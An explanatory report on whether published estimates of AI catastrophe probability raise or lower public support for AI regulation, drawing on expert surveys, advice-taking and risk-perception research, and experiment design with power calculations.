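# How stated probabilities of AI catastrophe affect support for AI regulation: the experimental evidence

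## What the question asks and what kind of experiment could answer it

AI researchers and professional forecasters now publish numerical estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom). Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses the term in its ordinary sense, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent disaster on a similar scale. The estimates differ widely. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

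People encounter stated probabilities of AI catastrophe in public arguments about whether governments should regulate AI. One claim is that someone who reads that the chance of disaster is 1% will worry less and be less willing to support safety rules, a pause or a ban. The number could have this effect on readers whether or not it is accurate. The claim could also be false, since a 1% chance of extinction is very high by the standards of any other technology. No experiment published by December 2026 appears to have tested the claim directly, by randomly assigning people to see a low or a high probability of AI catastrophe and then measuring their support for regulation.

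### What the published figures refer to

"Doom" can mean several things, and much of the spread in probability estimates comes from people answering different questions. Extinction means that humanity dies out, or very nearly. Catastrophe usually means mass death that humanity survives, though the threshold varies widely between studies. Disempowerment means that people live on but permanently lose control of their future.

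Probably the best-known figure, 5%, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. It was the median answer among the 1,321 who were asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A different random subset was asked about the same outcome arising from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the wording clearly affected the answers. A journalist could use this one survey to accurately report a figure anywhere from 5% to 19%.

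According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of early January 2024 were all variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They left out "disempowerment." The article also reports objections from researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. This dispute is about whether 5% is a good estimate, and it affects how readers respond to the number only if they hear about it.

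Lower figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and involved subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. In the summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, extinction means a human population below 5,000 and catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of argument and prizes for persuading others.

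The newest estimates look much higher, mostly because they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasoning between rounds. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The other study's threshold, 10% of humanity, is roughly 800 million people. Because both studies use the word "catastrophe", a reader who sees the two figures can't easily tell that they describe such different events.

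Experts' estimates also depend on the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher if progress up to 2030 is rapid than if it is slow.

| Source | Who answered, and when | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
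| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Hadshar | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Hadshar | AI experts, 2022 | AI extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Hadshar | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| Hadshar | AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 12% |
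| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, May–June 2026 | AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

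### How a survey experiment works

Asking people which of these figures they had seen and whether they favoured regulation would be little help in measuring the figures' effect on support. People who follow AI risk closely differ from everyone else in many ways besides the numbers they have read.

A survey experiment gets round this by letting chance decide who sees what. The researcher recruits respondents and asks some opening questions. Software then assigns each person at random to one of several groups, called arms. Each arm reads a different text, except for a control arm, which reads nothing or something neutral. Next comes a check that the information registered, for instance a request to repeat the number. Then everyone answers the same questions about AI, and the researcher compares the averages. Since only luck separated the arms at the start, a gap too large for luck to explain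 must come from the texts. (The comparison should include the people who failed the check. Those who remember a 20% figure may not be the same sort of people as those who remember a 0.1% figure, and dropping the forgetful lets the original problem back in.)

Without randomisation, it's hard to tell what caused a change in opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports polls of the audience at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. The arguments may have persuaded them, but attendees may also have felt social pressure to give higher answers, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.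 The audience had also chosen to come, and another 40 people answered only the first poll. With no control arm, there's no way to separate these explanations.

Kestin and Soares distinguish how likely people think the disaster is from how much priority they think it deserves. Testing the claim about low figures requires separate questions for four outcomes. *Believed probability* is the chance the respondent gives after reading, which may differ from the stated probability. *Concern* is how worried the respondent is. *Policy support* is how far they favour a particular measure, such as mandatory safety testing. *Action* is something that takes a little effort or money, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their survey payment. Demobilisation is a fall in concern, policy support or action caused by the information, so an experiment that measures only believed probability can't detect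 it.

People can think an AI catastrophe is unlikely and still be willing to spend money on the problem. Hadshar reports that the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different existential risks. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was well under 1%. On a third question, about allocating $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts, the superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear weapons, in their closing survey. The tournament was not a randomised experiment, and people who volunteer to spend months forecasting existential risks are not typical.

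### The ideal test

The cleanest design would give every group the same short passage and change only the probability in it. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) attributes the method's strength to the researcher's ability to vary a single feature of what people know. Most pairs of real estimates differ in more than the number. If one group reads the superforecasters' 0.38% and another reads the AI researchers' 5%, the source, the event and the deadline also differ.

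The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* provides a better pair of probabilities. A group worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. An experimenter could truthfully attribute either number to "a group of forecasters who studied the question" and keep the rest of the wording identical. Since each respondent would see only one group's estimate, they ought to be told about both groups after the last questionnaire.

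The experiment needs three arms: one that states a low probability of AI catastrophe, one that states a high probability, and one that uses the same passage with no number. Suppose 65% support regulation in the low arm and 70% in the high arm. The low figure might have reduced support, which is the claim under test, or the high figure might have raised it while the low one had no effect. If support in the no-number arm is 70%, the low figure reduced it. That arm has to keep the passage because merely mentioning an AI catastrophe may change minds, whatever the stated probability.

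The researcher also needs each respondent's prior, the probability they held before reading anything. Reading an estimate of 3% would reassure someone who started at 30% but warn someone who started at 0.1%. If both respond, average support for regulation may not change, and the study will seem to show that the numbers don't matter. Haaland and colleagues describe this cancelling out in experiments that tell people their place in the income distribution, where some had guessed too high and others too low.

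Priors also let the researcher work out how much weight people gave the figure. A simple model of learning is

$$\text{new belief} = \text{prior} + \lambda \times (\text{stated probability} - \text{prior}),$$

where λ, the learning rate, is 0 for someone who ignores the number and 1 for someone who adopts it outright. With a prior of 20%, a stated probability of 3% and a λ of one half, the new belief is 11.5%. So the belief has dropped 8.5 percentage points, and for support to drop by five, each point of lost belief would have to cost about 0.6 points of support. A flat result for support could mean that people ignored the number, or that they took it in and their views on policy didn't depend on it. Those are very different findings, and the belief questions are the only way to tell which one the researcher has.

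Beliefs about AI risk are also hard to measure. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. And a person who has just read "20%" may write down something near 20 without believing it, an effect called anchoring. In *Information Experiments*, Haaland, König and colleagues (2024) recommend asking on more than one scale, including a verbal one, and asking the same people again later, when anchoring should have faded. An AI study would therefore measure policy support right after people read the passage and again some weeks later. The review also suggests presenting the second survey as an unrelated study, so that respondents don't try to please the researcher. It adds that people draw conclusions about things the text never mentioned. Someone who reads the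 20% figure might decide that very powerful AI is coming soon, and that belief could shift their view of regulation by itself.

### How many people it would take

Suppose 70% of people support a regulation when they see no number, and the low figure really does cut this to 65%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for the number of people in each arm is

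$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}370.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person. The denominator is the square of the gap, so the required sample grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting a fall from 70% to 68% takes about 8,400 people per arm.

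Three arms of 1,370 make roughly 4,100 respondents. If only 60% of them return for the later survey, the researcher has to start with about 6,900 to keep the same power at the end. Testing whether people with high priors react differently from people with low ones requires an even larger sample, around four times the original if the difference between the two groups' reactions is itself five points. Asking about priors and policy views at the outset somewhat reduces the sample needed, because the analysis can then subtract part of the variation that existed before respondents read anything.

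A study with 200 people per arm would miss a real five-point fall about four times in five. If it found no difference between the arms, its 95% confidence interval would still run from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about nine, so the result would be compatible with either a large demobilising effect or a large mobilising one. With 8,400 people per arm, the same finding would rule out a fall of more than about a point and a half. Significant results from the smaller study would also be unreliable, because only a gap of nine points or more would reach significance. If it did detect the true five-point effect, it would report a fall of at least nine points, nearly twice the real size.

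## Why a low figure could lower support, raise it or leave it unchanged

A low stated probability of AI catastrophe reduces a person's support for regulation only if it lowers their own estimate and the lower estimate makes regulation seem less worthwhile. If either step fails, support stays the same or rises. For example, a figure of 1% won't reassure someone who thought the chance was 0.5%. Someone who thinks any real chance of extinction justifies strict rules will want them as much at 1% as at 20%.

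### From the stated number to belief

When people see another person's estimate, they tend to end up somewhere between it and their own. The simple model of learning describes this, and it can be rewritten as an averaging rule:

$$\text{new belief} = (1 - w) \times \text{prior} + w \times \text{stated probability}.$$

Here *w* is the learning rate λ under another name, read as the trust the reader places in the source.

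Psychologists have measured *w* many times, usually by asking participants to estimate a quantity, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise their own. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advisers who sounded unreliable, 37% towards those with a neutral description and 48% towards those who sounded expert. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an older review that put the usual range at 20% to 30%. So 0.3 is a reasonable, slightly cautious guess for a forecast read in a news story. It's only a guess because participants in some of these experiments estimated rents or coffee sales, which is not much like judging the chance of human extinction.

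Suppose the stated probability is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and *w* is 0.3. This figure alarms a reader with a prior of 1%, whose estimate rises to 2.2% (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2). It reassures readers who started at 11% and 50%, whose estimates fall to 9.2% and 36.5%.

These shifts can cancel out exactly. If an audience has three people at 1% for every two at 11%, the mean prior is 5%. After reading the 5% figure, those at 1% move up by 1.2 percentage points and those at 11% move down by 1.8. The mean stays at 5%, although everyone has changed their estimate.

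The value of *w* also differs between people. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, attendees who had previously heard only a little about AI risk raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Because the groups started from similar estimates, the pattern fits the idea that newcomers put more weight on what they hear, but the study had no control group and the expert group was very small.

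People may also trust frightening numbers more than comforting ones. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) describes an experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi in which participants received conflicting risk information from government and industry. They treated the higher risk as more informative, whichever side it came from. If that carries over to AI, a low forecast will reassure people less when a high one appears next to it, as often happens in articles about expert disagreement.

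### Expected cost

In the textbook account, people decide whether to support a precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it is likely to prevent. If the probability of that harm halves, so does the amount worth paying to prevent it.

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, applies this reasoning to AI. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the US produces per person each year. Avoiding a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000, and avoiding a 5% risk is worth $500,000. Jones counts only people alive today, and including future generations would raise all these sums.

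The $100,000 would be the price of removing the risk completely, which no actual policy can guarantee. Jones therefore models spending that removes only part of it. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can eliminate at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%, so ideal spending roughly halves when the probability halves.

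This near-proportionality does not hold outside that range. With the other settings unchanged, Jones's equation gives zero spending for any risk below about 0.24%, because even the first dollar does too little good. It gives about 5% of GDP at the superforecasters' 0.38%, about a third of GDP at 5% and a little over half at 50%. A reader who reasoned this way would see a large practical difference between 0.1% and 0.38%, though both look tiny.

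How well the spending works matters as much as the probability. Gilson (2026) reports that when Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of them because the risk was negligible or the precautions were useless. Jones is also calculating what a society *should* spend, and experiments on how people respond to risk give plenty of reason to doubt that voters think this way.

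### Thresholds

Surveys usually ask whether people favour a measure, yes or no, so even someone who carefully weighs costs and benefits will support it only if they put the probability of catastrophe above some cutoff. In an earlier paper, Jones calculates a cutoff of this kind, the largest one-time risk of killing everyone that a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. The lowest cutoff in his results is about 2%, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, and it assumes that AI does nothing to help people live longer. Someone with a 2% cutoff would still support a ban if their estimate of the risk fell from 20% to 3%, but would oppose it if their estimate then fell to 1%.

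People may also use a cruder threshold, sorting dangers into "safe" and "unsafe" and ignoring the safe ones. Laboratory work on insurance points this way. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money to insure against losing $4. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest, 1%. There the expected loss was four cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more. Raising the loss to $40 produced a similar split. The laboratory studies in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, and the paper discusses a probability threshold as one of two explanations.

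When people support regulation only if they put the risk above some threshold, average belief is a poor guide to policy support, because the same message can raise or lower support without changing the mean. Suppose the threshold is 2% for everyone in the earlier audience, whose mean stayed at 5%. Before reading the figure, only the two in five people at 11% support regulation. Afterwards everyone does, because the rest have moved from 1% to 2.2%. If the threshold is 10%, the same message lowers support from two in five to zero, because the people who started at 11% fall below it.

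The effect on support also depends on whether each person averages the stated figure with their own estimate. A mean *w* of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way to the stated figure, or from three in ten people adopting it while the rest ignore it. Suppose readers start at 50%, see a figure of 5% and support regulation only above a cutoff of 20%. If they all average, they end at 36.5% and support doesn't change. If three in ten adopt the 5%, support falls by 30 percentage points.

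The way a writer expresses the probability can also affect whether readers take the risk seriously. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt after being told their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that risk adds up to 1%. Similarly, a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.07% a year if the risk is spread evenly, and a reader might dismiss the annual figure but take the 5% seriously.

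A low figure may reduce support less when it is presented as uncertain. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, an insurance experiment with large sums at stake, again found that many people would pay nothing and many others would pay a surprising amount. When the probability was ambiguous instead of exact, fewer people paid nothing and those who paid offered more. Every probability of AI catastrophe is ambiguous in this sense. An article that gives "0.1%" without mentioning disagreement might therefore reduce support more than one that gives a range around the same number.

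### Probability neglect

Some dangers frighten people so much that they react to the outcome and barely consider its probability, which Sunstein called probability neglect. The standard demonstration is Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which people imagined an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless shock and said what they would pay to avoid taking part. The median was $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the bad outcome was losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18, so people took probability into account for the money but mostly ignored it for the shock.

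Sunstein looked for the same effect by asking 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, the mean payment was $71 for a risk of one in a million and $194 for a risk of one in 100,000. With a gruesome description, the means were $133 and $241. The proportional increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as the theory implies, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The more reliable result is that a tenfold rise in risk only about doubled the payment across all the students.

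People can be insensitive to probability even when they aren't frightened. In work by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues that Sunstein discusses, people were on average willing to pay the same amount for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. Each participant saw only one of these figures, and most people don't know whether one in a million is a high risk. The ideal experiment on AI has the same problem, because participants in each arm also see a single number with nothing to compare it to. In other studies Sunstein cites, comparisons with familiar risks made people somewhat more sensitive to probability, so "1%" alone may have a different effect from "1%" presented alongside the risks regulators accept from aircraft.

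If people neglect probability when they think about AI, a low figure does little to reduce support for regulation, and a high one does little to increase it. It is hard to predict whether they will. Human extinction is about as bad as outcomes get, but many readers may find it abstract and less vivid than an electric shock or a tumour. The number should matter less when a passage describes a catastrophe in detail than when the description is dry.

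Probability neglect also has a limit, because people still distinguish a small chance from none. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that strong feelings make people react more to the change from impossible to barely possible, and less to differences between most higher probabilities. On that view, whether people believed the chance of catastrophe was zero or 0.1% would matter much more than whether they believed it was 0.1% or 5%.

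### Fatalism

So far a higher probability has meant at least as much support, but it could also mean less if people conclude that disaster is coming whatever anyone does. The extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages, describes when this could happen. According to Witte (1995) in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, people first judge the threat by how severe the harm is and how likely it is to reach them. They do nothing if it seems trivial or irrelevant. If it seems serious, they ask whether the proposed response would work and whether they could carry it out.

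People who think the response would work try to control the danger. People who doubt it would work try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat, refusing to think about it or getting angry at whoever brought it up. Witte gives the example of someone who decides it's too late to prevent skin cancer and so stops thinking about it. People switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear at what Witte calls the critical point, where the threat begins to outweigh their confidence in the response. People with moderate confidence act more as the threat grows until they reach that point, and then act less. People with high confidence never reach it, so a greater threat always leads them to act more.

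A 50% chance of AI catastrophe could therefore increase support for a rule that readers think would work and reduce support for one they think would fail. The number may also change what they think of the rule, since they could take 50% as a sign that experts don't expect regulation to help. Withdrawing support for that reason wouldn't be irrational. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on precautions is zero when they can't reduce the risk.

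Witte's theory is mostly about personal habits such as using condoms or sunscreen, and it doesn't fully apply to politics. No voter can regulate an AI company alone, but favouring regulation in a survey takes no effort, so even a pessimist may say they favour it. Witte also counts angry protests by the neighbours of a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, and such protesters may well want more regulation.

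An experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic found signs of fatalism, but believing that the probability of catastrophe is high doesn't make everyone fatalistic. Kestin and Soares's audience put it at about 50% on average before the talk, yet 73% of them already strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority, and 85% did afterward. But people who have given up on the problem are less likely to attend a lecture about it, so we can infer little about everyone else from this audience.

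### What three arms would show

If an experiment showed each group of readers a probability of 0.1%, 5% or 50%, and readers accepted the figure they saw, the accounts would imply different patterns of support for regulation.

| Account | Shown 0.1% | Shown 5% | Shown 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Low, except for cheap measures | Much higher | Higher again |
| Threshold (cutoff of 2%) | Very low | High | Same as at 5% |
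| Probability neglect | Nearly as high as at 5% | High | Slightly higher than at 5% |
| Fatalism | Low, since the threat seems trivial | High | Falls if regulation seems futile |

Comparing only the 0.1% and 50% arms could be misleading, because equal support might mean either that people neglect probability or that support peaks somewhere in between and then collapses. The 5% arm distinguishes these explanations. It would also help to ask about both more and less burdensome measures. A 0.1% risk might be enough for almost everyone to support a mandatory safety test, while even a 5% risk might not be enough for many people to support a ban on advanced AI.

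Real readers won't accept the figure outright, which shrinks the differences between arms unevenly. With a prior of 10% and a *w* of 0.3, the three figures lead to beliefs of 7.0%, 8.5% and 22%. The stated probabilities of 0.1% and 5% differ by a factor of fifty, but the resulting beliefs differ by only 1.5 percentage points. Similar support in those two arms would not be evidence of probability neglect, because readers in both would hold nearly the same belief about the risk.

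That result depends on readers averaging in percentage points. They may think in ratios instead, so that a drop from 10% to 1% feels as large as a drop from 1% to 0.1%. Applying the same weights to ratios gives 2.5%, 8.1% and 16%, so a low figure has a far larger effect. The experiments on advice mostly involve ordinary quantities, where the choice between the two rules matters much less, so an AI study would have to test which rule its respondents follow.

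### New worries and unbelievable numbers

The averaging rule assumes that readers already have an estimate of the risk. Many people have never thought about whether AI could wipe out humanity, and even "experts put the chance at 0.1%" may worry them. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing an unlikely danger made people more concerned, even when most of the discussion was trustworthy assurances that harm was extremely improbable. One likely reason is that talking about a danger makes it easier to picture.

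Haaland and colleagues warn that information can direct people's attention as well as change their beliefs, so experiments can confuse the two effects. For AI, these effects could move support in opposite directions. Suppose support for regulation is 60% among people who read nothing, 70% among those who read a passage about AI catastrophe with no number in it, and 65% among those who read the same passage with a 0.1% figure. Adding the number reduced support by five points, but the passage with the number still increased support by five points compared with reading nothing. Someone deciding whether to include a low estimate in an article needs the first comparison, and someone deciding whether to publish the article at all needs the second. An experiment can measure both if it includes a control group that reads nothing about AI catastrophe.

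Readers may also refuse to believe a figure that is too far from what they already think. Haaland and colleagues note that researchers who want to change beliefs have to balance surprise against credibility, since extreme information can make its source seem less trustworthy. In the averaging rule, *w* would then shrink as the stated probability got further from the prior. If a reader starts at 50% and gives a figure of 5% a *w* of 0.3, their estimate falls to 36.5%. If they find a figure of 0.1% absurd and give it a *w* of only 0.05, their estimate falls only to 47.5%. The lower figure would therefore reassure them less. A claim of 99% could fail to alarm someone for the same reason.

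## Surveys of the probabilities people give and the regulation they want

A low stated probability of AI catastrophe can reassure people or alarm them, depending on what they believed before they saw it. Researchers have asked the public several times how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, and the typical answer has ranged from 1 in 30 million to 15%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in how researchers asked the question.

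### A 2% chance or a 1-in-30-million chance

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a public survey alongside its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, describes the respondents as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they were people "we just found on the internet". The 912 graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity goes extinct by 2100 from any cause, and 2% that AI causes it. The 2% falls between the superforecasters' figure and the AI experts'.

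In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample the questions in a different way. It first showed them ten events with their odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in X so that the chance of extinction was "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, with the AI estimate down by a factor of 600,000 from the earlier survey.

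The answer format and the examples changed at the same time, and either could explain most of the difference. Someone who thinks there is "hardly any chance" and has to give a percentage will tend to write 1 or 2, because those are the smallest whole numbers above zero. In the "1 in X" format, X has no natural upper limit. The examples gave people a sense of the odds of rare events, but they may also have acted as anchors. Both medians are close to the odds in the future president example, as if many respondents had decided that extinction was a bit less likely and chosen a slightly larger X.

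Separating the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples would take four randomly assigned groups. Two would answer in percentages and two as "1 in X". One group in each pair would see the examples, written in its own answer format (for percentages, 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the president). A fifth group could answer as "1 in X" after seeing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five. If its answers stayed in the range of a few per cent, the rare examples would be the main cause of the lower answers.

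The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published such an experiment. One of its employees, speaking personally in the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That's plausible, but experts could be much less susceptible and still change their answers greatly. If their answers fell by a factor only a hundredth as large, their 3% would become 1 in 200,000. The institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among five topics for future research, and Karger told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts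 in low-probability domains".

This is a serious problem for an experiment on stated probabilities. Suppose a reader sees the superforecasters' 0.38% and moves 30% of the way towards it. If their prior was 2%, their estimate falls to about 1.5%, which is mildly reassuring. If it was 1 in 30 million, their estimate rises to about 0.11%, more than 30,000 times what it was. Yet the same person could give either prior on different days. Most respondents probably had no number in mind, only a sense that the event was very unlikely, and the question determined how they turned that sense into a number.

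The format of a probability also affects how threatening it seems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review, reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more threatening than "5%", and "5 in 100" more threatening still. The review advises against asking people to compare "1 in X" figures with different values of X, as the graduates had to do. The effect of format may also help explain their answers. If 1 in 1,000 sounds worse than 0.1%, someone who wants to convey "negligible" has to pick a much bigger X. An experimenter who showed one group "0.1%" and another "1 in 20" would be changing the format along with the probability. The review suggests giving a figure in more than one format and recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

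Estimates vary widely, even among people who answer in percentages. In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the population would have said exactly zero. The median therefore describes the views of rather few people. Hearing that the chance is 5% would alarm the many people whose own estimate is lower and reassure the many whose estimate is higher.

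That median is also more than seven times the graduates' 2% on nearly the same question. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and the samples differed, so there is no good way to tell how much opinion changed.

| Who answered | Event | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 912 college graduates, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | Percentage | Median 2% |
| Graduates from the same sample | Extinction by AI by 2100 | "1 in X", after ten examples | Median 1 in 30 million |
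| US adults, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | Extinction by AI within ten years | Verbal scale | About two thirds "not at all likely" |
| US adults, June 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | Extinction by AI by 2100 | Percentage | Median 15%, mean 26% |
| Harvard audience before a talk (Kestin and Soares) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Choice of ranges | Median in the 40–60% range |

The Harvard audience answered a version of a question to which AI researchers had given a median answer of 5%. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference between the two groups' answers to who chose to attend, but they also mention the ranges respondents could choose from, an added parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and more than two years of progress in AI.

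### Wanting regulation without expecting extinction

Most US adults who think AI won't cause human extinction soon still support regulating it, which suggests that people don't support regulation mainly because they think AI will probably kill everyone. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 US adults, 66% thought extinction by AI within ten years "not at all likely". But 70% thought a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and 21% thought it should not.

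Those two numbers are enough to put a floor under the overlap. Even if every single person who didn't favour regulation belonged to the group that ruled extinction out, the share holding both views would be

$$66\% + 70\% - 100\% = 36\%.$$

So at least 36% of adults saw no real chance of extinction within the decade but still wanted an FDA for AI. That is more than half of those who saw no real chance, and the true share was probably higher. Some of them may have been worried about a later date, but 78% of adults rated extinction below "moderately likely" even over fifty years. By the same arithmetic, at least 48% of adults gave that answer and still wanted regulation.

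Most respondents wanted regulation for reasons other than a belief that AI was bad on balance. While 31% expected it to do more harm than good, 48% expected the reverse, and 72% said they worried about it little or not at all in daily life. People are used to governments regulating things they're glad to have, and mentioning medicines in a question encourages them to think of AI in that way.

People's estimates of extinction risk seem to have mattered more for their support of stronger measures. Rethink Priorities also asked about a pause on some kinds of AI research, which 51% supported and 25% opposed. People who thought extinction within fifty years was more likely were more inclined to support the pause. For FDA-style regulation, the association was in the same direction but "not robust", and whether people expected AI to do more good than harm was a better predictor of support. If a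 low p(doom) reduces support for any measure, it seems more likely to do so for a pause than for a licensing agency, which fits the expected-cost account.

These polls date from a few months after ChatGPT's release, when many respondents would have had little experience of AI. More recent polls also show large majorities for regulation, though the organisations behind some of them have an interest in the result.

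### What the recent polls asked

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% no regulation. Democrats and Republicans differed by five points. 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

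In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. It also reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

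About two thirds of respondents to this survey put the chance that advanced AI developed *without proper safeguards* would cause "significant harm to humanity" at 61% or more. This makes the public look far more pessimistic than the medians above do, but "significant harm" could mean mass unemployment. Someone could also answer 80% and still expect safeguards to be put in place and prevent the harm. The question is closer to asking whether safeguards are necessary than to asking for a p(doom), so it would be odd if people who gave high answers did not also favour regulation.

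A 2025 survey of Australians came closer to this report's question because it gave respondents actual probabilities to weigh. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports the results from 933 people. About 94% said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. (This happens to match the graduates' median estimate for extinction by AI this century in the "1 in X" format.) Few respondents can have had the aviation figure in mind, and they probably meant that AI should be very safe and that somebody should check it.

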